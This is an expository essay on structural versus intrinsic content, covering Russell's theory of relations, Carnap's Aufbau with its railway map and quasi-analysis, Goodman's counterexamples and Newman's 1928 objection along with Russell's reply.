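# Structural and Intrinsic Content in Science and in Neural Representation

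## What is the difference between structural and intrinsic?

A structural description of a set of things covers the relations between them, such as which ones follow, cause or lie near others. An intrinsic description covers what the things are like in themselves. Philosophers have argued for about a century over how much of what we learn from science is structural. The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap claimed in 1928 that all of it is. That same year, the mathematician Max Newman objected to a similar claim by Bertrand Russell, arguing that a purely structural description gives hardly more than the number of things described.

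The argument later spread to the study of minds. A neuroscientist can describe how the states of a brain relate to one another, and an AI researcher can do the same for an artificial neural network, a program that computes by passing numbers among many simple linked units. Whether those relations determine what any one state represents is a separate question. Both debates use a few logical terms, and people who skip the definitions tend to misunderstand one another.

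### Relations and their structure

In *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, Russell (1919) defined the extension of a relation as the set of ordered pairs it holds between. The extension of fatherhood is every ordered pair of people whose first member is the father of the second. This leaves out the biology, law and feeling that fatherhood involves, but he held that mathematicians need nothing more than the extension. Two relations with different meanings can have the same extension, much as "man" and "featherless biped" pick out the same creatures. In this report, a relation is a set of ordered pairs unless an author adds more to the definition.

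Russell next asked when two relations are alike, using a map as his example. If one town is north of another, its dot on the map is above the other's, and if it is west of the other, its dot is to the left. More generally, a one-to-one pairing of the members of two sets is an isomorphism if a relation on the first set holds between two items exactly when a relation on the second holds between their partners. The structure of a relation is what all the relations isomorphic to it have in common. Russell identified this structure with the class of all such relations, just as he identified the number three with the class of all trios, and Carnap adopted the idea.

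Two relations have the same structure if the same unlabeled diagram can represent both, with a dot for each item and an arrow for each pair that stands in the relation. The diagram preserves the number of items and features such as whether the relation is transitive (whether, whenever arrows lead from one dot to a second and from the second to a third, an arrow also leads from the first to the third). It omits what the items are and what the relation is.

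### A chain and a cycle

Suppose a chain has three items, with an arrow from a to b and another from b to c. Three siblings, Ada, Ben and Cleo, form this chain if the arrow means "is the next older sibling of". Three stations on a one-way railway line form it if the arrow means "is the stop just before". Three brain states would also form it if the first triggered the second and the second triggered the third, though real neural circuits are far messier than this illustration. If Ada, Ben and Cleo are paired in order with the stations and the brain states, every arrow matches.

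A small change in the relation can mean that the two patterns no longer match. If the relation is "is older than", Ada also bears it to Cleo, which adds a third arrow. Each arrow in the chain still has a counterpart in the new pattern, but the third arrow has no counterpart in the chain. The mapping from the chain to the new pattern is therefore a homomorphism, which preserves arrows in one direction, but not an isomorphism, which has to preserve them in both.

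We can still tell the three dots of the chain apart without their labels. One dot has an arrow going out and none coming in, one has both, and one has only an arrow coming in. Each of these is a purely structural description, which picks out one item by logical features of its relations alone, without mentioning age, trains or neurons. In logical notation, with R for the relation, a is the x such that xRy for some y and yRx for no y.

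If we add an arrow from c back to a, the chain becomes a cycle. Every item now has one arrow in and one arrow out, and no description in terms of arrows alone can tell the items apart, because the cycle has symmetries. A symmetry, or automorphism, is a reshuffling of the items that leaves the pattern of relations unchanged. Three items have six reshufflings, and three of these preserve the cycle: moving nothing, moving every item one place along, and moving every item two places along. Moving every item one place along takes a to b without changing the pattern, so any description in terms of arrows that is true of a is also true of b. Moving them one more place shows that it is true of c.

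Any reshuffling that moves an item in the chain changes the pattern of arrows. When this is true of a finite pattern, each item has a description that fits no other item.

Adding a fourth item that points at a breaks the cycle's symmetry. a becomes the only item with two arrows coming in, so b can be identified as the item a points to, and c as the item b points to. Whether a structure singles out its members can therefore depend on how much of the surroundings we include. Even when it does, we can't tell from the structure what the members are, since "an arrow out and none in" fits Ada, the first station and the first brain state equally well.

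### Intrinsic and extrinsic properties

The usual illustration is mass and weight, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) also uses. A bag of flour's mass is an intrinsic property because it depends on the flour itself. Its weight is extrinsic because it depends on how the bag interacts with the planet under it, so the same bag would weigh less on the Moon.

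The American philosopher David Lewis offered several tests for the distinction, and the most convenient uses perfect duplicates. Any perfect duplicate of a thing shares its intrinsic properties, but duplicates in different surroundings will differ in their extrinsic properties. Suppose we copied Ada atom for atom and placed the copy in a house with no other children. The copy would have Ada's mass and bones but would be nobody's elder sister, so a place in the chain is extrinsic to whoever occupies it.

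It is tempting to conclude that "relational" is simply the opposite of "intrinsic". That is a mistake. Most people have longer legs than arms, which is a matter of how two parts of them compare, and yet a duplicate would share it. Relations between things can be intrinsic as well. Two coins lie a metre apart because of how they are placed with respect to each other, while one singer is as popular as another only because of what other people think. So if someone copies a row of three coins, gaps included, the copy has the same spatial pattern. The pattern is intrinsic to the row, although each coin's place in it is extrinsic to the coin. (Some philosophers deny even that shapes and distances are intrinsic, because they may depend on the curvature of the surrounding space.)

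Philosophers who complain that science leaves out the intrinsic usually mean something stricter than the duplicate test requires. A ball's roundness passes that test, but it seems to consist in spatial relations among the ball's parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* calls such a property relatively intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to the thing itself but rests on extrinsic properties of the thing or of its parts. An absolutely intrinsic property has no such basis.

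Mass served above as the model of an intrinsic property, but the philosopher David Chalmers has argued that physicists ultimately specify mass only as a propensity to accelerate under certain forces. If he is right, physics describes mass only insofar as mass is relatively intrinsic.

Writers in this area often use "structural", "relational", "extrinsic" and "dispositional" interchangeably. *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables* points out that these terms are not equivalent, because a disposition such as fragility is not a relation. Intrinsic content matters most to the dispute. It is whatever a thing, a relation or an experience is like beyond its place in a structure. The definition includes relations because being an elder sister is very different from being the previous stop, even when the two relations have the same structure.

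### Two meanings of "content"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the *Aufbau* (the short name of Carnap's 1928 book) explains that Carnap held that science deals with the form of objects and not their "content". Here, "content" means intrinsic content. Philosophers of mind also use the word for representational content, which is what a state stands for or is about. For example, someone who sees an apple on a table is in a state that is about an apple.

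States with representational content can be inaccurate. In *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, Holger Lyre (2022) holds that a perceptual experience with content must have accuracy conditions, and that illusions and hallucinations fail to meet them. Intrinsic content has no such conditions. A thought about Ada may be mistaken, but the intrinsic properties of the brain cells behind it are neither right nor wrong.

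Confusing structural with intrinsic content can lead to a bad argument: science leaves out content, thoughts have content, therefore science leaves out what thoughts are about. Both premises may be true, but the conclusion does not follow, because "content" means intrinsic nature in the first premise and what a thought is about in the second. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Proving that a brain's wiring fixes what its states are about would not show that those states have no nature beyond the wiring.

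One of the two kinds of content may be intrinsic and the other extrinsic. Some philosophers have held that what a person's beliefs are about depends only on that person's intrinsic properties. Tyler Burge argued against this view in 1979. If Burge is right, perfect duplicates in different surroundings can have beliefs about different things, so representational content is partly extrinsic.

Conscious experience is harder to classify because it seems to have both structural and intrinsic content. An experience is about something, and there is also something it is like to have it, which philosophers call its phenomenal character. Lyre argues that phenomenal character is simply content that someone experiences, and that both are entirely relational. This is a theory rather than a definition, and testing it requires first distinguishing content from phenomenal character.

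### Three strengths of "structural"

The word "structural" also has more than one meaning. In its weakest sense, it means a purely logical pattern. Chalmers, in *Revelation, Humility, and the Structure of the World*, gives the general form of such a description: there exist certain relations and certain entities such that these entities stand, or fail to stand, in those relations, with only logical words to fill in the details. In this form, the description of the chain is that there exist a relation and three things such that the relation holds from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and between no other pairs. This is true of Ada, Ben and Cleo, but also of a spoon, the Danube and the Eiffel Tower, because nothing yet requires a relation to be more than a list of pairs, and anyone can write down the list needed. Newman's objection starts from this freedom to choose any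 list of pairs as the relation.

On a stronger reading, we name the relations but not the things they relate. If the relation is "lies one metre west of", the spoon, the Danube and the Eiffel Tower no longer qualify. Lyre illustrates the idea with triangles. Three points at equal distances from one another are interchangeable, like the items in the cycle. If the distances are 3, 4 and 5 metres, the points can be told apart, because only one of them, for instance, is where the 3-metre and 4-metre sides meet. Lyre adds that telling them apart in this way still ascribes no intrinsic property to any of them. But if we replace the lengths with three different unnamed relations, each joining one pair of points, the points become interchangeable again.

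The remaining reading concerns patterns of laws. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers takes a physical theory to be, roughly, the claim that there are natural properties and relations with certain lawful and causal connections to one another and to experience. ("Natural" excludes arbitrary lists such as the one with the spoon.) The properties are identified only by their roles, so mass is whatever plays the mass role, but "law" and "cause" keep their meanings.

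A law covers cases that never arise as well as those that do. If three brain states once occurred in a row by coincidence, they form a chain under the named relation "comes just before", but not under a law by which one state causes the next in normal conditions.

Each addition rules out more candidates, but "near", "cause" and "law" are not words of logic, and anyone who relies on them should give some account of how people come to understand them. A strict structuralist may suspect that these words introduce intrinsic content unnoticed. According to Chalmers, early structuralists such as Carnap and Russell hoped to use only logical and mathematical words. Chalmers also allows words for causes, laws, natural properties, parts and experiences.

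Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by structure. Critics who call structure empty are usually thinking of the logical pattern, while defenders who find it rich are usually thinking of causes and laws, so both can be right.

Richer patterns can still fit more than one set of things. Russell compared the problem to knowing a language's grammar but none of its vocabulary, and having to work out which meanings of the unknown words would make a given sentence true. He thought that human knowledge of nature is closer to this situation than most people suppose.

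A brain may be in a similar position. In Lyre's account of perception, the sense organs convert light, pressure and chemical contact alike into neural activity, which seems to hide the nature of the outside cause. The imagined chain of three brain states matches the siblings and the stations equally well. The siblings also match the brain states, yet nobody would say that Ada represents a brain state. If many different things fit one pattern, what makes the pattern about one of them in particular?

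## What did Carnap claim that science describes?

Carnap (1928) claimed in *The Logical Structure of the World* that scientists describe only patterns of relations. Many different things can fit one pattern, so it is hard to see how a scientific statement could be about anything in particular. Carnap answered that in a varied enough pattern each thing has a different place, so scientists can single out a thing by its place without having to point at it.

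### From properties to structure

Carnap begins in section 10 with two ways of describing a group of things. A property description lists the features of each thing separately. For example, a is 20 years old and tall, and b is 21, short and thin. A relation description gives only the relations between the things, such as that a is the father of b, b is the mother of c, and a is 60 years older than c. We can often infer a description of one kind from a description of the other. In these examples, we can infer from the ages that b is a year older than a, and from the family relations that a is male and b is female. But the inferred description always contains less information than the original, so neither kind is a rewording of the other.

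He then claims that scientists aim to make every theory a pure relation description. In his example, physicists still use colour words like "red" and "blue", which look like names of properties, but by the 1920s these words were abbreviations for rates of oscillation in the wave theory of light. Before that theory, physicists could not translate the colour words, and Carnap took this as a sign that their account of light was unfinished.

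In section 11, Carnap drops the names of the relations as well. This leaves a structure description, which includes only formal features, such as whether the relation is transitive or symmetrical (always holding in both directions, as "is a contemporary of" does). The unlabeled diagram of dots and arrows shows all the formal features and nothing else. If every arrow is a double arrow, we know that the relation is symmetrical, but the dots could be people who know each other or towns with a direct telephone connection.

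Carnap concedes in section 12 that this makes his thesis sound paradoxical. Mathematicians may be able to work with structure alone, but an empirical scientist surely has to know whether she is talking about people or villages. He agrees, but says she can find this out from structure.

To explain how, he turns in section 13 to two ways a name can get its meaning. One is ostensive definition, which means pointing at the thing and saying "That is Mont Blanc". The other is a description that fits exactly one thing, such as "the highest mountain in the Alps". Such descriptions usually mention something else, in this case the Alps, and that name needs explaining too. Carnap's railway example is meant to show that this chain of explanations doesn't have to end with someone pointing, although it seems that it must.

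### The railway map

Carnap describes a railway map of Europe and Asia with all the names removed and the shapes and distances distorted, so that only the connections between stations are reliable. To put the names back, we would in principle inspect the actual railways, but Carnap lets us use a second map that has the names on it.

We start with the junctions where the most lines meet. Suppose there are twenty junctions with eight lines each. For each junction, we count the stations along every line before the next junction, which gives eight numbers. Two junctions will hardly ever have the same eight. If some do, we compare how many lines meet at their neighbours and whether those neighbours are directly connected to one another. If that fails, we go on to the neighbours' neighbours. Once we have identified a single station, the rest are easy, because only a few names are possible for the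 stations next to it.

This is the method that distinguished the three dots of the chain, applied to a much larger diagram, and it gives each station a purely structural description. But if the network has a symmetry, two stations may have exactly the same position in it, and the method can't tell them apart. Carnap's solution is to add further relations, such as roads and telephone lines. We may not name these relations, so each has to appear as another unlabeled diagram. Carnap assumes that someone who inspects the geography can work out which diagram shows the roads. This is a large assumption, because that person has to identify a relation by its structure, and there may be many relations to choose from.

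If roads and telephones are not enough to distinguish two places, we can add relations of population, trade, climate and history, until we have used every relation known to any science. If the two places are still alike, Carnap concludes that no science can distinguish them. I might be in one and not the other, but he denies that this is an objective difference, because in the other place there would be a man just like me, who also says that he is here and not there.

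In section 15 Carnap goes further and says that the two places would be identical in the strictest sense, though he postpones his reasons. This is hard to accept. If the three items of the cycle were all that existed and no other relation distinguished them, his claim would imply that they were a single item. The diagram would then be one dot with an arrow back to itself, which is a different structure from the original cycle of three dots. Carnap's weaker claim, that any description scientists could give of one item would fit the others equally well, avoids this problem.

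Others had fixed the meanings of words without pointing before Carnap. In 1899 the mathematician David Hilbert published axioms for geometry in which "point" and "line" mean whatever satisfies the axioms, and the philosopher Moritz Schlick extended this method of implicit definition to other concepts. Carnap compares his own method with Hilbert's but notes that Hilbert's axioms have to be consistent and define a whole class of possible objects, while a structural description of a station has to fit exactly one station in an actual network. Only observation can establish that it does, and we can also discover facts about the station that do not follow from the description.

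### The argument from objectivity

In section 16, Carnap states his full thesis that, given enough information, we could replace every name in a scientific statement, including the names of classes and relations, with a structural description. At first we would also have to say which group of things the description applies to, such as the railway stations of Eurasia. But he believes that all the sciences ultimately deal with a single domain of objects, so we could eventually leave this out too, and the statement would be about structure alone.

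Friedman (1987), in *Carnap's Aufbau Reconsidered*, explains that the single domain matters a great deal because relations that have the same structure when taken separately may have different places in the structure of the whole. For example, the order of moments in time and the order of points on a line have the same structure, so we couldn't tell them apart by structure if we considered only those two orders. We can tell them apart within the whole because the line is part of a three-dimensional space and time is not.

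Carnap thinks that scientists can and must restrict themselves to structure. His reason is that scientific statements have to be objective, by which he means that they hold for everyone who might judge them. Yet each person's knowledge starts from a private stream of experience. He first says that the contents of these streams are completely different, but then corrects himself and says that they are incomparable, because it makes no sense to compare what a sensation is like for one person with what it is like for another. Without such a comparison, nobody could know that the contents differ. But he says that certain structural features are alike in all the streams. If so, only structure can be common to everyone, and objective statements have to be about structure.

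The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had already argued that only the relations between sensations, not the sensations themselves, have objective value. Carnap calls this a step in the right direction, but says we have to go on to the structure of the relations, because relations also have a quality of their own that people can't communicate. He credits Russell with seeing this first, in his 1919 book.

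This further step is the least well supported part of the argument. Carnap takes it in a short note on his sources and does not defend it there. If he had stopped where Poincaré did, his thesis would have been about structure in a stronger sense, in which relations keep their names. He would not have had to claim that logical words are enough, but he would have had to explain how people come to share the meaning of a word like "similar" when they can't share the meaning of "red".

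The premise that streams of experience have the same structure also needs evidence, and Carnap postpones this until he has built his system.

### Building qualities out of similarity

Carnap started his system with one person's experiences because he wanted the order of his definitions to follow the order in which people come to know things. He says he could have started with physical objects instead.

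The basic items in Carnap's system are elementary experiences. Each is everything that a person is conscious of at one moment, including the whole visual field, any sounds and smells, and the person's mood. Carnap refused to start with patches of colour or single notes because he was influenced by the Gestalt psychologists, who held that people perceive wholes first and only later distinguish the parts. In his system, an elementary experience has no parts or properties.

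The arrows stand for recollected similarity, or Rs. Rs holds from experience x to experience y if the person compares a memory of x with y and finds them alike in some respect. Rs runs only from the earlier experience to the later one, and Carnap then uses this direction to define the order of time.

If experiences have no parts, it is not obvious how to define a colour or a note. Carnap's solution is a procedure he calls quasi-analysis, which he introduces with the example of a chord. When someone plays C, E and G together on a piano, he says, the listener hears one undivided sound. A trained listener seems to hear three notes in it only because the chord resembles three families of other chords. Saying that the chord contains C means that it belongs to the C family.

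In *Structures and Procedures* (1986), W. M. Goodman works through the first steps with short lists of numbers. In one example, a person has had five experiences, numbered 1 to 5, and Rs holds from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3, from 1 to 5, from 2 to 4, from 3 to 5 and from 4 to 5.

We first ignore the direction of the arrows and count each experience as similar to itself. Carnap calls the resulting relation part similarity. It has seventeen ordered pairs: the original six, the same six reversed, and each of the five experiences paired with itself.

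Next we look for similarity circles. A similarity circle is a class of experiences that are all part similar to one another, and it includes every experience that is part similar to all its members. Experiences 1, 3 and 5 are all part similar to one another. Experience 2 is not part similar to 3 or 5, and experience 4 is not part similar to 1 or 3. So 1, 3 and 5 form circle A. The other circles are B (1 and 2), C (2 and 4) and D (4 and 5).

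Finally, we treat each circle as if it were a quality that its members share:

| Experience | Qualities |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and B |
| 2 | B and C |
| 3 | A |
| 4 | C and D |
| 5 | A and D |

We worked out from the list of pairs alone that experience 1 had two qualities and experience 3 had one. But we don't know whether A is a colour, a smell or a feeling of boredom.

The example treats experiences as similar only if they share exactly the same quality. But Rs also holds between an experience of light blue and one of dark blue, so a circle will often cover a range of neighbouring qualities, and Carnap needs another step to separate them.

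Suppose each experience has one of six hues, arranged in a ring: red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet. Two experiences are part similar if their hues are the same or next to each other. Each circle then contains the experiences of two neighbouring hues. Only the yellow experiences belong to both the orange-yellow circle and the yellow-green circle, so we can recover yellow as the overlap. Carnap calls the result a quality class. Roughly, it is the largest class that the overlaps between circles do not divide.

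Real experiences have many qualities at once. An experience with blue in one part of the visual field may happen to have red in another, so unrelated circles can share a few members. Carnap ignores such overlaps if they cut off only a small part of a class.

For the six hues, the procedure produces six classes in a symmetrical ring, so we cannot tell from the ring which class is yellow. Carnap does not expect the procedure to identify individual colours. As Friedman points out, he defines them only after he has constructed the physical world, where he can describe green as the colour of foliage.

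### Nelson Goodman's counterexamples

In 1951 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in a detailed study of Carnap's system that quasi-analysis can give the wrong qualities. Pincock uses three experiences to explain Goodman's two main objections in *Carnap's Logical Structure of the World*.

In the first case, which Nelson Goodman called companionship, experiences 1, 2 and 3 all have quality a, and experiences 2 and 3 also have quality b. The class of 2 and 3 can't be a similarity circle, because 1 is part similar to both and has to be included, so the procedure finds a but misses b.

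The second is the problem of imperfect community. For example, experiences 1 and 2 share quality a, 2 and 3 share quality b, and 1 and 3 share quality c. Each pair is part similar, so all three form a circle. The procedure then assigns them a common quality, although no quality is shared by all three. Circle A in the earlier example could have arisen this way.

In a third, ordinary case, the three experiences share one quality and nothing else. Each experience is similar to the other two in all three cases, so the list of similar pairs is the same. Anyone who has only that list must give the same answer each time, and it will be wrong in two of the three cases. No computer program could distinguish the cases using only the list, although W. M. Goodman wrote a program to construct similarity circles and argued that its method could get around Nelson Goodman's counterexample.

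Further experiences help with companionship. If a fourth experience has b without a, it is part similar to 2 and 3 but not to 1, so b gets its own circle. Further experiences help less with imperfect community. A fourth experience that has only a produces a correct circle for a, but the false circle of 1, 2 and 3 remains.

Carnap himself recognized part of the problem, writing that quasi-analysis can fail in unfavorable conditions, for instance if one colour never occurs without another. In a simpler example, where things have one or more colours that are not systematically linked, he noted that such failures become less likely with more things and fewer colours per thing on average. But his own starting point was elementary experiences, each of which includes a whole visual field and everything else the person is conscious of. Each therefore has a great many qualities, which makes his starting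 point about as unfavorable as it could be in that respect.

Carnap replies that the procedure goes wrong only where the person's own thinking would also go wrong. He says that a detailed investigation supports this, but omits it for lack of space. His defence has some force if he wants only to reconstruct what a person could know, but it doesn't seem to fit the examples. Suppose I had three experiences, and one pair shared a colour, another pair a smell and the remaining pair a sound. I would not normally conclude that all three had something in common.

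By 1961, when he wrote a preface to the second edition, Carnap thought relying on a single relation was too artificial. He said he would now start with several relations, such as similarity of colour and closeness in the visual field, and with items like a red of a certain type at a certain place and time. This would avoid some of the difficulties with sense qualities, but it would also take as given much of what quasi-analysis was supposed to construct.

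### Sight as the five-dimensional sense

If quasi-analysis has produced the right quality classes, Carnap can then sort them into senses. Two qualities belong to the same sense if a chain of similar qualities connects them. For example, a chain of similar colors connects red to blue, but no such chain connects red to the sound of a trumpet.

Carnap identifies sight by counting dimensions. He takes a visual quality to have five, two for its place in the visual field and three for hue, saturation and brightness. A musical note has two, pitch and loudness. Since he believes no other sense has five, he defines the visual sense as the one with five dimensions. The definition does not mention eyes, light or what it is like to see. It illustrates what he means by a purely structural description, except that it still depends on Rs, the one relation he has not yet described structurally. He tries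 to eliminate Rs near the end of the book, and this attempt leads directly to Newman's objection.

The definition has a technical flaw, which Nelson Goodman also noticed. Carnap uses a standard mathematical definition of dimension that was designed for continuous spaces. It assigns a line one dimension because we cut off a small region of a line at points, and a surface two because we cut off a small region of a surface along a curve. In a finite collection of separate points, nothing has to be cut, so the dimension is zero. Carnap assumes that a person has only finitely many elementary experiences, which can yield only finitely many quality classes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, every sense therefore has dimension zero, so dimension can't distinguish sight from the other senses.

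The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb showed in 2011 that the problem can be solved with a different notion of dimension and a different set of basic experiences. He also argued that a revised system could avoid all of Nelson Goodman's and Quine's objections if its definitions only have to preserve the empirical content of scientific statements. These results suggest that the general project is more viable than its critics thought. But they don't show that Carnap's original construction works, because they change both its starting point and what it has to achieve.

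Another difficulty would remain under any definition of dimension. In his 1961 preface, Carnap said that the definition of sight relies on a psychological law about people with normal colour vision. Someone whose colours varied in only two ways would have a visual sense with four dimensions, so Carnap's description would not fit it. Yet such a person can see and can do science. Carnap's argument from objectivity assumes that everyone's experience has the same structure in the relevant respects. This person's experience does not, so Carnap would need to find another structural feature that all sighted people's experiences share.

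### What was the system for?

For several decades, most English-speaking philosophers read the *Aufbau* as an attempt to reduce science to sense experience. W. V. Quine gave the best-known version of this reading in 1951. He thought Carnap was trying to translate every meaningful statement, one at a time, into the language of logic and sensations.

Quine argued that the attempt fails when Carnap moves from private experience to physical things. Carnap makes this move by assigning colours to points in space and time according to rules, for example that the colours should change as slowly and move as little as possible. The whole assignment may have to change as a person has more experiences. Pincock explains that Quine thought this fell short of translation because we can use the rules to choose an overall assignment, but not to replace the words "is at" in the statement that a certain colour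 is at a certain point. Carnap admitted in the book that this part of the construction was not fully satisfactory, and by 1961 he had given up the claim that such definitions were always possible.

Nelson Goodman was interested in how Carnap constructs qualities from individual experiences. He used the failures of quasi-analysis to argue for a system that works in the opposite direction, starting from qualities.

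Friedman argues that both readings miss the main aim of the book, which is to explain how knowledge can be objective. Carnap spends most of his technical effort on private experience and only sketches the physical world. If he had mainly wanted to reduce physics to sensations, he could have taken sensations for granted and concentrated on physical things. He also says repeatedly that a system based on physical objects would be just as legitimate. This makes sense if his purpose is to give every concept a place in a single structure. Private experience is then the hardest test, since it is where people would most expect to have to explain concepts by pointing. Friedman sees the influence of Kant here, and of the German philosophers who revived Kant's ideas. Alan Richardson developed this interpretation further in the 1990s.

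Carnap's later account does not entirely support Friedman. In the 1961 preface, Carnap described the book's thesis as the claim that it is "in principle possible to reduce all concepts to the immediately given". He was writing more than thirty years later and may have been influenced by how others had read the book. But Friedman accepts that the *Aufbau* does defend a form of empiricism, so the two aims are compatible. The objectivity reading is closer to the text on how the two fit together, since Carnap says in section 66 that starting from one person's experiences is acceptable only because science is concerned with structure.

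Which of the book's failures matters most depends on the reading. If Carnap's goal was to translate science into the language of sensations, the project fails because it leaves the words "is at" untranslated. If his goal was objectivity through structure, he could start from physical objects instead of private experiences and avoid Quine's objection. But he would still need at least one named relation, and his statements would not be purely structural as long as that name remained.

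## Does structure alone tell us more than a number?

Near the end of the *Aufbau*, Carnap tried to eliminate Rs, the last named relation in his system. In April 1928 Newman explained why that step loses so much. He was writing about Russell, who had made a slightly weaker claim than Carnap's in 1927.

### Russell's claim about the unperceived world

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell used the word "percepts" for the events that make up people's experience. He thought we know both what our own percepts are like and how they are related, but know the rest of the physical world only by inference, as the cause of our percepts. In such cases, he wrote, "it is only structure that we can validly infer".

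The inference relies on the principle that different effects have different causes. If I hear two notes of different pitch, two different stimuli must have reached my ear. If I hear a scale, I can infer that the stimuli also form a series, ordered by some feature that corresponds to pitch, but not what that feature is like. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this kind of knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from other people.

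Newman also illustrated why Russell believed in unperceived events. Suppose people treat a few small patches of a large white screen, and the treatment brings out red arcs. If the arcs all fit a set of concentric circles, people can reasonably conclude that the circles run through the rest of the screen. The arcs are like the percepts of several people looking at one table from different sides, and the missing parts of the circles are like the events that nobody perceives. Newman was willing to accept this inference, but he objected to the further claim that we know only the structure of the missing parts.

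### Counting the relations on three things

Any three things, a, b and c, form nine ordered pairs, including the pairs of each thing with itself. A relation, in Russell's sense, is a set of ordered pairs. Each of the nine pairs can be included or left out, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible relations.

How many of these form a chain like that of Ada, Ben and Cleo? We can choose the first item in three ways and the second in two, and then only one item is left. So there are six:

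| Order | Pairs in the relation |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | (a, b) and (b, c) |
| a, c, b | (a, c) and (c, b) |
| b, a, c | (b, a) and (a, c) |
| b, c, a | (b, c) and (c, a) |
| c, a, b | (c, a) and (a, b) |
| c, b, a | (c, b) and (b, a) |

We didn't need to know anything about a, b and c to write this table, so the statement "some relation makes these three things a chain" is true of any three things.

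By contrast, the claim "the relation 'is the next older sibling of' makes these three people a chain" is true of Ada, Ben and Cleo, but would be false if Cleo came from another family. It excludes 506 of the 512 possible sets of pairs, whereas the claim that some relation or other forms a chain excludes none.

The number of relations varies from pattern to pattern, but it is never zero. Only two of the 512 relations form a cycle, because moving every item one place along a cycle gives the same pairs again. The number of ways n things can have a given structure is n! (the number of ways to order them) divided by the number of the structure's symmetries. This gives 6/1 = 6 for the chain and 6/3 = 2 for the cycle.

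### The proof for any structure

To prove this in general, suppose a theory describes a structure with a thousand items, related by R. We can pair the items one to one with any thousand things in the world, then define a new relation that holds between two of those things exactly when R holds between the items they are paired with. In symbols, if f takes each item to its partner, the new relation is the set of all pairs (f(x), f(y)) such that xRy. This definition makes f an isomorphism, so the thousand things have the structure that the theory describes.

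Newman's objection still holds if the theory mentions several relations, because the same pairing carries all of them across. Adding relations helped Carnap distinguish the stations on his railway map, but any collection with enough members can still have the unnamed pattern, however rich it is.

The proof also works for infinite collections, provided that we count every set of pairs as a relation. Georg Cantor proved in the 1870s that we can pair the points of a line, one to one, with the points of three-dimensional space. So there is a relation under which the points on the edge of a ruler form a three-dimensional space. Russell wrote in 1919 that if the world of appearances has three dimensions, the world behind it must have three as well. But if we know only that some relation gives the unperceived world three dimensions, everything we know about it is also true of the ruler's edge.

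This is why Newman thought Russell's claim would make physics trivial. His example was the question of whether matter consists of atoms, which he regarded as a question about structure. The London Underground has an atomic structure in his sense, because the best way to describe it is to give a plan of each station and then a map that shows every station as a single dot. Physicists had to find out whether matter is like this. But if "matter is atomic" means only that some relation arranges the unperceived events in this way, the number of events would have been enough to settle the question.

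Newman saw that Russell might name the relation that gives the world its structure, probably calling it "causal continuity". But the name adds nothing if "causally continuous" means only "related by whatever relation has this structure". If we know anything more about causal continuity, then we know something non-structural about the unperceived world.

### Would it help to exclude artificial relations?

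The six relations in the table are just lists. Newman considered the natural objection that no scientist means such things by "relation". He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and real if it has other properties. Russell might then try to claim that some real relation has the structure in question.

Newman answered that real relations are just as easy to find. Demopoulos and Friedman explain his example in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. It has four objects and a relation that links the first to each of the other three, but does not link those three to one another. If we label the first object with a Roman letter and the others with Greek letters, the relation "has a label from a different alphabet" links exactly the same pairs, and it isn't merely a list of them.

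The same trick turns a spoon, the Danube and the Eiffel Tower into a chain. Suppose these are the favourite things of Ada, Ben and Cleo respectively, three siblings listed from oldest to youngest. The spoon then bears a real, if silly, relation to the Danube, since the person whose favourite is the spoon is the next older sibling of the person whose favourite is the Danube. The Danube bears the same relation to the Eiffel Tower.

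This step is less secure than the counting argument. In both examples someone has actually linked the objects to letters or to people, but nobody has labelled the unperceived events of the world. If the pairing is an arbitrary list, a relation defined through it may seem no more real than the list. Anyone who objects this way, however, has to say which pairings and relations are good enough, and "not merely a list" is no longer a sufficient criterion.

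Russell might reply that he meant an important relation. He had used this word in his book for a different problem. Geometry is true of sets of numbers as well as of physical space, and he called the physical interpretation the important one because it is connected with what we observe. That distinguishes one collection of things from another, but Newman's problem arises after we have decided which things we are talking about. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives an example in which we paint a line between every two people in a group who know each other. "Knows" and "has a painted line to" then have the same structure and relate the same people. If we know only which people they relate, we have no reason to call one relation more important than the other.

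For unperceived events, then, importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of certain relations. Newman called this idea absurd and concluded that Russell had to give up the strict division between structure and quality. Carnap and, much later, David Lewis accepted something close to the idea Newman rejected.

### Russell's letter

Russell replied on 24 April 1928, in a letter that he later printed without comment in his autobiography. He admitted that his claim that we know only the structure of the physical world was "either false or trivial", and said he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed this himself. He agreed that if we attribute nothing but a structure to the world, we say something only about how many things it contains. He added that this is less trivial than it seems if the number is finite, as it may well be.

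He then said that he had not meant what he wrote. He had always assumed that unperceived events are continuous in space and time with percepts, and that a percept and an unperceived event can be co-punctual, which roughly means that they overlap in a common region. He thought that people can perceive this relation among their percepts. He had not yet worked out how far this relation alone would answer Newman's objection, and he asked whether Newman had any positive suggestions.

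Scholars disagree about how much Russell conceded. Votsis says he abandoned pure structuralism in his later work. Demopoulos and Friedman think he seems to have given it up, but never explained how we acquire non-structural knowledge. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that Russell never changed his mind, and that readers have misunderstood the letter because a "not" is missing from the remark in brackets. Landini thinks Russell meant that the claim is less trivial if the number is *not* finite.

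Landini's argument concerns relations that well-order a collection, which means they arrange its members in a line so that every non-empty part of the collection has a first member. Every well-ordering of three things has the same structure, so the number of things fixes the structure. But infinitely many things can be well-ordered with different structures. For example, we can arrange the whole numbers as 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, or we can start from 1 and put 0 after all the rest. Only the second arrangement has a last member. Since Russell assumed infinitely many well-ordered events when he constructed points of space-time, Landini concludes that the number of events did not fix their structure, and that Russell's theory already avoided the objection as he understood it.

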